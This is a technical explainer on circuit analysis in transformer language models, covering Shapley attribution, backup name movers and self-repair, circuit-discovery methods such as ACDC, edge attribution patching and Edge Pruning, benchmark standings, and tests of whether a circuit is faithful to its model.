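The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total effect so that the shares always add up to 100%. Imagine restoring the components one by one in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when its turn comes. With v(S) as the score when only the set S is intact, and ∅ as the empty set, the value for two components is:

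φ(A) = ½[v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({A, B}) − v({B})]

- In the OR case this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½.
- In the AND case it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½.

The shares are sensible but identical in both cases. A researcher cannot use Shapley values alone to distinguish a model with a spare component from one that would fail if it lost either component, so the interaction is worth reporting too.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four conditions:

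- The shares add up to the total.
- Interchangeable components get equal shares.
- A component that never changes the score gets nothing.
- If the score is the sum of two others, each component's share is the sum of its shares of those two.

An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of components. The three name movers and eight backup name movers together have 2,048 subsets, which is manageable, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can instead sample random orders of the components. Each order of the 144 heads requires 145 measurements, and a stable average may need many orders. *Conditional Co-Ablation* cites Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method by Ghorbani and Zou, as an example of averaging over many subsets.

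The method also assumes that the score is meaningful for every subset, including those that leave almost the whole network ablated. The shares therefore depend on the replacement value, as the results of any ablation do. Giving every order equal weight is also a choice. If A alone produces the behaviour in the intact model and B produces it only when A is missing, B still receives half the credit. That may suit someone deciding which parts to prune, but it misdescribes how the intact model reaches its answer.

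### Components with a negative contribution

A component has a negative contribution if removing it improves the chosen score. Wang and colleagues found this for the two negative name movers in their path-patching experiments. Such a component isn't necessarily harmful, because the sign of its contribution depends on the task and the score. McDougall and colleagues, whose work Ahmad and colleagues summarise, later showed that one head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. This looks harmful on IOI, where the model is nearly always right, but could help on text where the model's first guess is often wrong.

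Negative components also make circuits harder to judge. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit can match the full model's score by including half of the positive components and none of the negative ones. KL divergence reduces this problem because it penalises deviations in both directions.

A negative component can also hide the importance of an earlier one. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) calls the neuron's normal behaviour erasure, and its disappearance after an ablation anti-erasure. An experimenter who measures only the total effect can't distinguish anti-erasure from a backup component taking over.

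### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and selected the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect. Before the ablation, only four of these heads behaved much like name movers. Two others attended to both names equally and copied both, and the remaining two mainly copied the subject, which is the wrong answer.

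*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the handover in more detail. On its prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups do part of the repair. That drop is smaller than the direct gain of 1.11 that holding them fixed cancelled, so other components presumably made up the difference. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, as expected from an OR-like arrangement.

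The backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. As a control, the experimenters removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, then ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance had grown. This ranking identified the backups no better than chance, with a score of 0.40, compared with 0.941 when they removed the name movers.

Evidence that the method works on other circuits is weaker. The experimenters tested four groups of heads and measured how much of the repair depended on each remaining head. The correlation with their ranking was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12.

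### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on other prompts. They compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after the ablation.

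In the example prompts, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute much more, while the others hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the compensation after early ablations, and the MLP blocks accounted for nearly all of it after ablations at layer 23 of 32.

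Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout but has backups, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that can work without them.

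### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation extends beyond narrow tasks. They replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text, in several model families and on up to a million tokens. For each token they calculated:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and found self-repair in many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

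Part of the cause is the final normalisation. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream's vector shorter. The normalisation then divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and no other component changes, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

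Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. The same rescaling would add only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.55, which helps explain why normalisation did little to mask L9H9's contribution on IOI.

For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, on 99% when they used the mean, and on all of them when they used zero. Across models, they estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because the ratio behind it is unstable and they had to cap it between 0 and 100%.

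Anti-erasure is another cause of self-repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that did most to repair one head restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, even though the layer has 11,008 neurons. The responsible neurons change with the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers of a chosen head on more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda also consider a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. Each layer may improve a draft of the answer in the stream, so a later head does a task that an earlier one left undone. In support, they found that backup name movers start copying names when given the stream that the regular name movers read. However, the model did not seem to compensate for the loss of induction and previous-token heads, and the S-inhibition heads are hard to explain as independent improvements to a draft.

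They think self-repair does limited harm to the search for circuits, because ablating an important head usually still has a visible effect even when other components partly compensate. The harm is greater for borderline components and on narrow tasks where compensation may be complete.

### Whether compensation starts with the ablation

The terms "backup" and "repair" suggest that a component switches on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the apparent repair comes from a relationship already active in the intact model. In four models that judge statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carry 53–57% of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal in these neurons on the λ scale described earlier, where 1 is intact, 0 carries no information about the answer and −1 is fully reversed. They then measured the contribution E of each later component:

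E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is the strength of the connection. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is removed and 4 when it is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions well at two new values. A component that switched on only after a failure would have produced a flat line followed by a jump. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

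The results support a gradual response over a sudden switch. But a negative slope doesn't show that a component opposes the right answer in the intact model. For example, the backup name movers already contribute 0.57 to the right answer before the ablation, but would still count as counterweights if that contribution grows as the name movers' signal weakens. The four larger models were tested on only one task, with components chosen because their output vectors raised or lowered the scores of words related to truth.

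In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in intact models from five of seven families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed the previous layer's output. When they strengthened the previous layer's output, the reversal grew almost in proportion. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector. Much apparent repair could therefore come from the loss of a routine correction. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup name movers.

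### Single weights

A single weight is the smallest component one can ablate. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when individual weights matter across a model's whole training distribution instead of on one task. They set one MLP weight to zero, ran the model on a large text sample and found the tokens where its predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

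To test a rule, they ablated the weight everywhere except where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (loss under the rule − intact loss) / (loss with the weight ablated everywhere − intact loss)

They also calculated this score for the opposite rule, which keeps the weight only where the original rule does not apply. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75%, its opposite recovered at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the tokens. The second condition matters only when a weight's effects on different tokens interact. If the effects simply add up, the two recoveries sum to 100% and the condition is redundant.

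The stricter results count only weights whose rules passed reliably on ten new samples of text. In two models trained with most weights held at zero, 15.0% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights qualified, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary dense models. Changing the language model that wrote the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

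These rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Most single weights also have tiny effects on the loss, ranging from above 0.001 to below 0.000001, where numerical noise dominates. As with larger components, a weight may seem unimportant because others can replace it. Rare exceptions, known as super weights, are individually critical to a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested for them in nine models and confirmed their importance in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B.

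## Selecting a whole circuit

Scoring components one at a time doesn't yet give a circuit, because the members of a circuit may replace, oppose or depend on one another. The aim is to find the smallest set that keeps the behaviour when the experimenter ablates everything else. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as an optimisation problem:

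minimise E[D(P_model, P_circuit)] while removing at least a chosen share of the edges

P_model is the intact model's prediction, P_circuit is its prediction with everything outside the circuit ablated, and D is usually the KL divergence. The ablated parts normally take their values from a corrupted prompt.

### The number of possible circuits

A network with n removable parts has 2ⁿ possible circuits. Conmy and colleagues represented GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,000 edges, so the number of possible circuits has more than 9,600 digits. Knowing the circuit's size in advance would hardly help. One circuit they found has 68 edges, and there are about 10²¹⁰ ways to choose 68 edges from 32,000.

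The removable parts can be nodes, such as heads and MLP blocks, or the edges between them. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes the input of only one receiver. Conmy and colleagues give each head separate query, key and value inputs, so an edge circuit can show that an S-inhibition head affects a name mover's query but not its value. A node circuit shows only that both heads matter.

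This detail takes a lot of computation because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) count 2.3 million edges between two MLP layers of GPT-2 when every neuron is a node. Most researchers therefore either study edges between whole heads and blocks, or study neurons and ignore the edges. Coarse units can make a circuit look much larger than it is, because the circuit must keep a whole MLP block even if the behaviour needs only a few of its neurons.

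### Greedy search

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the method of Conmy and colleagues, removes edges one by one:

1. Start with the full graph and choose a tolerance τ.
2. Work through the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current node, substitute the value from the corrupted prompt, run the model and measure the KL divergence from the full model's predictions.
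4. If the divergence is less than τ above that of the current circuit, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

Step 4 compares each candidate with the current circuit rather than the full model, so many small losses can add up to a large one. Even so, ACDC worked well on Greater-Than. The 68 edges it kept all belonged to the circuit other researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types.

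ACDC runs the model once for every edge. Bhaskar and colleagues found that it took more than five hours on GPT-2 small with 200 IOI examples. The same kind of graph for the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama has 3.87 million edges, so ACDC would take about 26 days even if each run were as fast as on GPT-2 small.

The one-by-one test also mishandles redundancy. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC discards the first one it tests and keeps the other. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the model's two routes. Conmy and colleagues saw the order of testing affect their results in one case.

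ACDC can also miss negative components. It never recovered the negative name movers when the score was the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small tolerances. On two tiny transformers built to run a known program, ACDC did poorly when it used corrupted values as replacements, but with zeros it found the exact circuit at any positive tolerance.

### Gradient scores

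Gradient methods estimate the effect of every ablation at once. A gradient measures how fast the model's score L would change if an internal value changed slightly. Multiplying it by the size of the intended change gives a straight-line estimate of the result. Attribution patching does this for nodes, and edge attribution patching (EAP) does it for edges. Seth and colleagues give the formula for an edge from u to v:

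score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

Here x_u is the sender's output on the original prompt, x′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∂L/∂x_v is the gradient at the receiver's input. The result estimates how far L would fall if the experimenter patched that edge. Scoring all the edges takes one run on the corrupted prompt and one forward and backward pass on the original. The experimenter then keeps the highest-scoring edges.

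The estimate fails when the model's response is not linear. Suppose a component's value x reaches the output through a neuron that computes min(x, 1). The neuron saturates at x = 1, so increasing x further has no effect.

| x on original prompt | x on corrupted prompt | True drop after patching | Gradient estimate | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

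In the first row, patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at x = 3 is zero, so the component looks irrelevant. In the second row, the gradient at 0.5 is 1, and the estimate is five times too large because the straight line continues past the point where the neuron stops responding.

Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient over m points between the corrupted and original values:

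score = (x_u − x′_u) · (average gradient along the path)

In the first row, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is ⅓, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct drop of 1. With evenly spaced points, 5 steps give 0.6, 10 steps give 0.9 and 100 steps give 0.99, so a more accurate estimate takes more computation. Seth and colleagues recommend this version, EAP-IG, as the default. Another variant, EAP-GP, follows a curved path chosen to avoid saturated regions and takes about twice as much computation. RelP changes how the gradient passes back through the network and needs no path. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests it as a substitute for integrated gradients.

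Ablating one component at a time can miss components that back each other up, and even a perfect estimate of a single ablation has the same problem. Suppose the neuron computes min(a + b, 1), where a and b are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. On the original prompt, patching either alone doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero too. Integrated gradients also give zero if the path changes only a. If the path changes both together, as it can when the experimenter interpolates the input embeddings, each receives ½, which is also its Shapley value.

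Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found a real case in the IOI circuit. With exact patching, which uses no linear approximation, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the regular name movers only 0.14. When the researchers also held later components at their normal values so that these could not compensate, the backup name movers scored 0.60 and the regular ones 1.16.

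To turn scores into a circuit, researchers must also choose whether to rank components by signed score or by size alone. Ranking by size can include components that work against the behaviour. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour disappeared when they patched the top-ranked heads. On a scale where 1 matches the effect of patching every head, signed EAP scored 0.56 and unsigned EAP scored 0.39.

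Different gradient methods also select different edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the top 200 edges from each of two methods, across two models and ten tasks. Of the edges picked by at least one method, 42% on average were picked by both. Random selection would rarely produce an overlap above 5.8%, but each method still picked about 80 edges that the other left out.

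### Learned masks

Mask methods turn the choice of a circuit into a training problem. Every node or edge gets a gate z between 0 and 1, and the receiver of an edge from j gets

z · y_j + (1 − z) · ỹ_j

where y_j is the sender's value in the current run and ỹ_j its value on the corrupted prompt. At z = 1 the edge is intact and at z = 0 it is ablated. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the gates to minimise

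loss = KL(model, circuit) + λ × (expected number of open gates)

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Because all the gates change together, the method can account for some interactions that single ablations miss.

The finished circuit needs gates that are fully open or closed. A step function produces such gates, but its gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold, so gradient descent can't adjust them. One solution is a straight-through estimator, which applies the hard 0 or 1 in the forward pass but uses the slope of a smooth curve in the backward pass. OpenAI's pruning procedure for weight-sparse models also uses a surrogate gradient of this kind.

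Another solution is the hard concrete distribution, which Edge Pruning and several other methods use. These methods add random noise to a learned number a, map the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, stretch that range to −0.1 to 1.1, and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Without noise, a = 3 becomes 0.95 after the sigmoid and 1.04 after stretching, so the gate is exactly 1. Likewise, a = −3 gives exactly 0. On some training steps the noise moves such a gate to a value between 0 and 1, and the gradient can then change a.

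Training a mask can also produce a circuit where there should be none. Conmy and colleagues ran an older mask method, subnetwork probing, on a control network with reset weights. Training still reduced the loss when the replacement values were zeros and, to some extent, when they were corrupted values. Some of what the mask learned evidently came from the fitting rather than from anything in the trained network.

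### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues applied masks to edges. Each component may then receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so Edge Pruning stores those outputs separately and sums them again at every input, which takes more memory than the usual code. They also added gates on whole nodes, because it was hard to reach very small circuits by training with edge gates alone.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, they compared three methods after removing about 96.6% of the edges:

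| Method | KL with 200 examples | Time | KL with 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

A model that chose between the two names at random would have a KL divergence of about 0.69, so only Edge Pruning found a useful circuit at this size. The methods performed more similarly on simpler tasks. The comparison used EAP without integrated gradients, so it provides little evidence about the repaired version, which uses them.

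The main demonstration was on CodeLlama-13B, which is more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False" after either an instruction or three worked examples.

| Prompt | Edges kept, of 3,872,820 | Circuit accuracy | Full-model accuracy | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82.00% | 90.00% |
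| Worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the model's edges. Their accuracy is within three percentage points of the full model's, but they give a different answer from it in roughly one case in ten, so some of their mistakes are different. The circuits share 653 edges, which is 62.7% of the edges in the smaller one. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The work was a large step in scale in 2024, but it took 32 H100 GPUs, and the team could interpret only a small region of the result.

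### Masks from blocks down to neurons

Haider and colleagues instead put masks on nodes at several levels at once, from whole attention and MLP blocks to heads and individual neurons. Removing a block also removes everything inside it. Each level has its own size penalty, and a single training run selects the circuit.

The finer gates removed many parts that a coarse circuit would have kept. For IOI, the method kept all 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small but removed a third of their hidden neurons. For the task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, it kept three MLP blocks and only 3.6% of all hidden MLP neurons.

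| Task | Heads kept: EAP | Edge Pruning | Node pruning | KL: EAP | Edge Pruning | Node pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 116 | 41 | 21 | 2.447 | 0.360 | 0.600 |
| Pronouns | 106 | not run | 37 | 0.148 | not run | 0.490 |
| Greater-Than | 113 | 74 | 28 | 0.086 | 0.039 | 0.006 |

Node pruning kept the fewest heads every time, but matched the full model most closely only on Greater-Than. Counting heads also favours it, because edge methods can keep a head for a single connection. Its clearest advantage is that it used 6.3 GB of memory, compared with 33.4 GB for Edge Pruning and 72.8 GB for EAP. However, it does not identify which of the remaining nodes pass information to which.

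The IOI circuit it found is also hard to reconcile with the one Wang and colleagues described. It has 11 heads in the first layer, 10 in the last three and none in between, so it omits all the induction and S-inhibition heads. Yet its logit difference is 3.20, close to the full model's 3.18. Haider and colleagues note that the late heads match the known position of the name movers, but this doesn't explain why the other heads are missing. One possible explanation is that the corrupted sentences repeat the name in the same place as the originals. An ablated S-inhibition head would then still pass on the correct position signal, so training would not favour keeping it. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the original model uses a circuit like this.

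### Standings on the MIB benchmark

MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, compares these methods on the same tasks: IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. Each circuit is scored by f, a normalised recovery of the logit difference that is 0 with everything ablated and 1 for the full model. Two measures summarise the curve of f against circuit size. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is a perfect match with the full model. A circuit that leaves out the negative components can have an f well above 1, which raises CPR but worsens CMD.

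Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported results for late 2025 on a hidden test set. A few of them show how the methods compared:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small: CPR | CMD | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
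| Sign-stable selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 0.08 |

The hybrid ensemble, from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, averages three gradient methods with a version of edge pruning that starts from EAP-IG scores. Sign-stable selection, by Nikankin and colleagues, recomputes EAP-IG scores on resampled data and drops edges that help on some samples and hurt on others. It then chooses from the remaining edges by integer programming instead of taking the highest-scoring ones.

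On IOI, the methods have nearly the same CMD, although a random ranking scores 0.75. The CPR and CMD figures in the same row must come from different circuits, because a curve that is on average 0.03 away from 1 cannot have an area of 2.43. How well a method scores therefore depends on how its circuits were chosen for each measure.

Matryoshka attribution, or MAttr, led in September 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, designed it to avoid training a separate mask for each circuit size. At every step, it draws a random size k and turns the learned scores into soft gates that add up to k. This removes the need for a size penalty, and one run gives a ranking from which the experimenter can cut a circuit of any size. A sweep with older mask methods takes about 50 times as much compute. After a single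 step of plain gradient descent, MAttr's expected scores are a weighted form of integrated gradients, and further training can correct their errors. Its rankings largely agreed with those of the weaker gradient methods on heads and differed mainly on MLP blocks.

An average CPR of 5.6 means the circuits typically favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. MAttr was trained to maximise the logit difference, which rewards leaving out components that lower it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran MAttr's published circuits and those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on the public test set. The average CMD over 12 combinations of model and task was about 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. MAttr's lead on CPR is therefore weak evidence that it explains the model best. The problem may be the training target rather than the method, since MAttr can be trained with other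 losses, including ones that penalise overshooting.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge the overshooting problem and identify another. CPR measures circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits containing more than half the network take up half the range. A random ranking gains about 0.25 in that half only because the circuit grows to include everything. On their own measure, which gives small circuits more weight and counts only whether the right answer scores higher, MAttr was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind.

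JuntaLearner ablates the candidate set itself and rewards damage to the behaviour, whereas MAttr ablates everything outside the set and rewards preserving the behaviour. JuntaLearner starts with large sets, so that backups are ablated together with the components they replace, and then shrinks them. In the 15 combinations that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, removing JuntaLearner's heads did more damage than removing MAttr's in 12, while MAttr's heads preserved the behaviour better in 8.

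JuntaLearner improved only slightly on exact one-at-a-time patching. With one configuration per model, it scored 0.65 for damage, compared with 0.64 for signed patching. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14–16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching. Exact patching was faster on the two smaller models, so the simplest method is still a strong choice for ranking heads in those models.

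## Testing whether a circuit is faithful to its model

Different methods often select different circuits for the same behaviour, and a circuit can score well just by leaving out the components that work against the answer. Researchers therefore need separate tests of whether a circuit is the part of the model that produces the behaviour. These tests also rely on ablation, so their results depend on how the experimenter ablates.

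### Four criteria

Let F(S) be the model's score, such as its average logit difference, when the experimenter keeps the components in S and ablates the rest. M is the full set of components, C is the proposed circuit, M \ C is the set of components outside the circuit, and ∅ is the empty set.

| Criterion | Scores to compare | The circuit passes if they are |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | F(C) and F(M) | close |
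| Necessity | F(M \ C) and F(∅) | close |
| Completeness | F(C \ K) and F(M \ K), for every subset K of C | close |
| Minimality | F(C \ K) and F(C \ (K ∪ {v})), for every member v and at least one K without v | far apart |

A complete circuit responds as the full model does when both lose the same set of components, K. Completeness includes the two criteria above it in the table, because the comparison tests sufficiency when K is empty and necessity when K is the whole circuit. In a minimal circuit, every component makes a difference in at least one situation.

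Wang and colleagues explain why completeness is needed with the OR case, in which either of two routes is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing one route is sufficient, but if the experimenter ablates that route in both the circuit and the model, the model still answers correctly but the circuit cannot. A circuit containing both routes is complete, but each component looks unnecessary when ablated alone, because the other route still produces the answer. In the minimality test, the experimenter can therefore ablate other components (K) first.

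Researchers usually report sufficiency as a normalised score:

normalised score = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Subtracting F(∅) excludes the score that the model gets even with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.1 and the fully ablated model 1, the simple ratio is 78% but the normalised score is 70%. Many papers call this normalised score "faithfulness", although it covers only one of the four criteria.

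### The IOI circuit under these tests

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by replacing every other head's output with its mean over sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. They didn't subtract the fully ablated model's logit difference as a baseline, but that model should favour neither name, so the normalised score would probably be similar.

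"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which omits the backup name movers, the negative name movers and some of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. A test of sufficiency alone would therefore favour the smaller circuit, even though it leaves out more of what the model does.

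A 26-head circuit has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested completeness on random subsets, whole classes of heads and subsets built by a greedy search for the largest mismatch. With random subsets and whole classes, the 26-head circuit closely matched the model and the simpler circuit did not. The greedy search found mismatches of up to 3.09 in the 26-head circuit, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference, and similarly large ones in the simpler circuit. The subsets responsible mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them. They acknowledge that the 26-head circuit fails their hardest tests, which means it is incomplete.

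To test minimality, they found a situation for each head where removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a weak test, because they could choose the situation in which each head looked most useful.

Statistical tests can make such thresholds less arbitrary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns three criteria into hypothesis tests: whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it is minimal. The researchers applied these tests to six published circuits. The Docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation, passed the minimality test. Two of the six could lose 20% of their connections and still approximate the model almost as well.

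### How the choice of test changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that an experimenter makes when testing a circuit:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | layers, heads and MLP blocks, separate head inputs, neurons |
| What to ablate | a component's whole output, one edge, or one complete path from input to output |
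| What to put in its place | zero, noise, a mean, or a value from another prompt |
| Where to ablate | every token position, or positions that depend on the circuit |
| Direction | corrupt a normal run or restore a corrupted one |
| Which set to change | the circuit or everything outside it |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two made all six choices the same way. Researchers also have to choose a score, such as logit difference or accuracy.

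Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of connections between heads but tested by ablating whole heads. That test keeps every connection among the 26 heads, including those the circuit leaves out. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. They find this concerning because ablating connections tests the original hypothesis more exactly.

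Other changes also moved the score:

- Values from single altered sentences gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads.
- Ignoring the token positions specified in the circuit lowered the score.
- Using more sentences to calculate the mean raised it.
- Sentences in which the repeated name came first scored higher than those in which it came second.

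Under some combinations the score even fell below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 4, while the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, but calculating a percentage for each prompt (200% and 50%) and then averaging gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. The second gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

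An average can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the IOI prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores this extreme can arise when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should match the model consistently, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

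Their other two cases were the Docstring circuit, from a four-layer model with no MLP blocks, and a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall which sport an athlete plays. The Docstring circuit did much better when they ablated the connections outside it by replacing their values with means than with values from altered prompts. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions lowered its score, which suggests that the model also does important computation at other positions.

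In the sports task, the baseline depended on the replacement values. With mean values, the fully ablated model was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing among three sports. With values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those values pointed to the wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% with these values. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than to find a full circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

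### What "the correct circuit" means

Miller and colleagues conclude that the correct circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation method and the score the experimenter chooses. Their clearest evidence is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt changes nothing. Replacing it with zero removes the positions and breaks the model. Whether this connection belongs in the circuit therefore depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

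ACDC appeared to do poorly on compiled models when it used values from corrupted prompts, because Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation. Miller and colleagues redefined the circuit to match the replacement values and changed two other search methods so that they ablated connections. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Zero ablation is the better test for an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit that is meant to include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one that only has to choose which name. There is less choice when a circuit specifies connections and token positions, because the test should then account for both. The claim that a set of heads is "the circuit" for a task is incomplete without qualification.

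The same ambiguity can make a group of neurons look more specific than it is. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons for each by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing the group reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The values hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing had removed a steady signal that the model needs, which the comparison with random neurons could not reveal. There was no sign that the signal carried information about a particular city.

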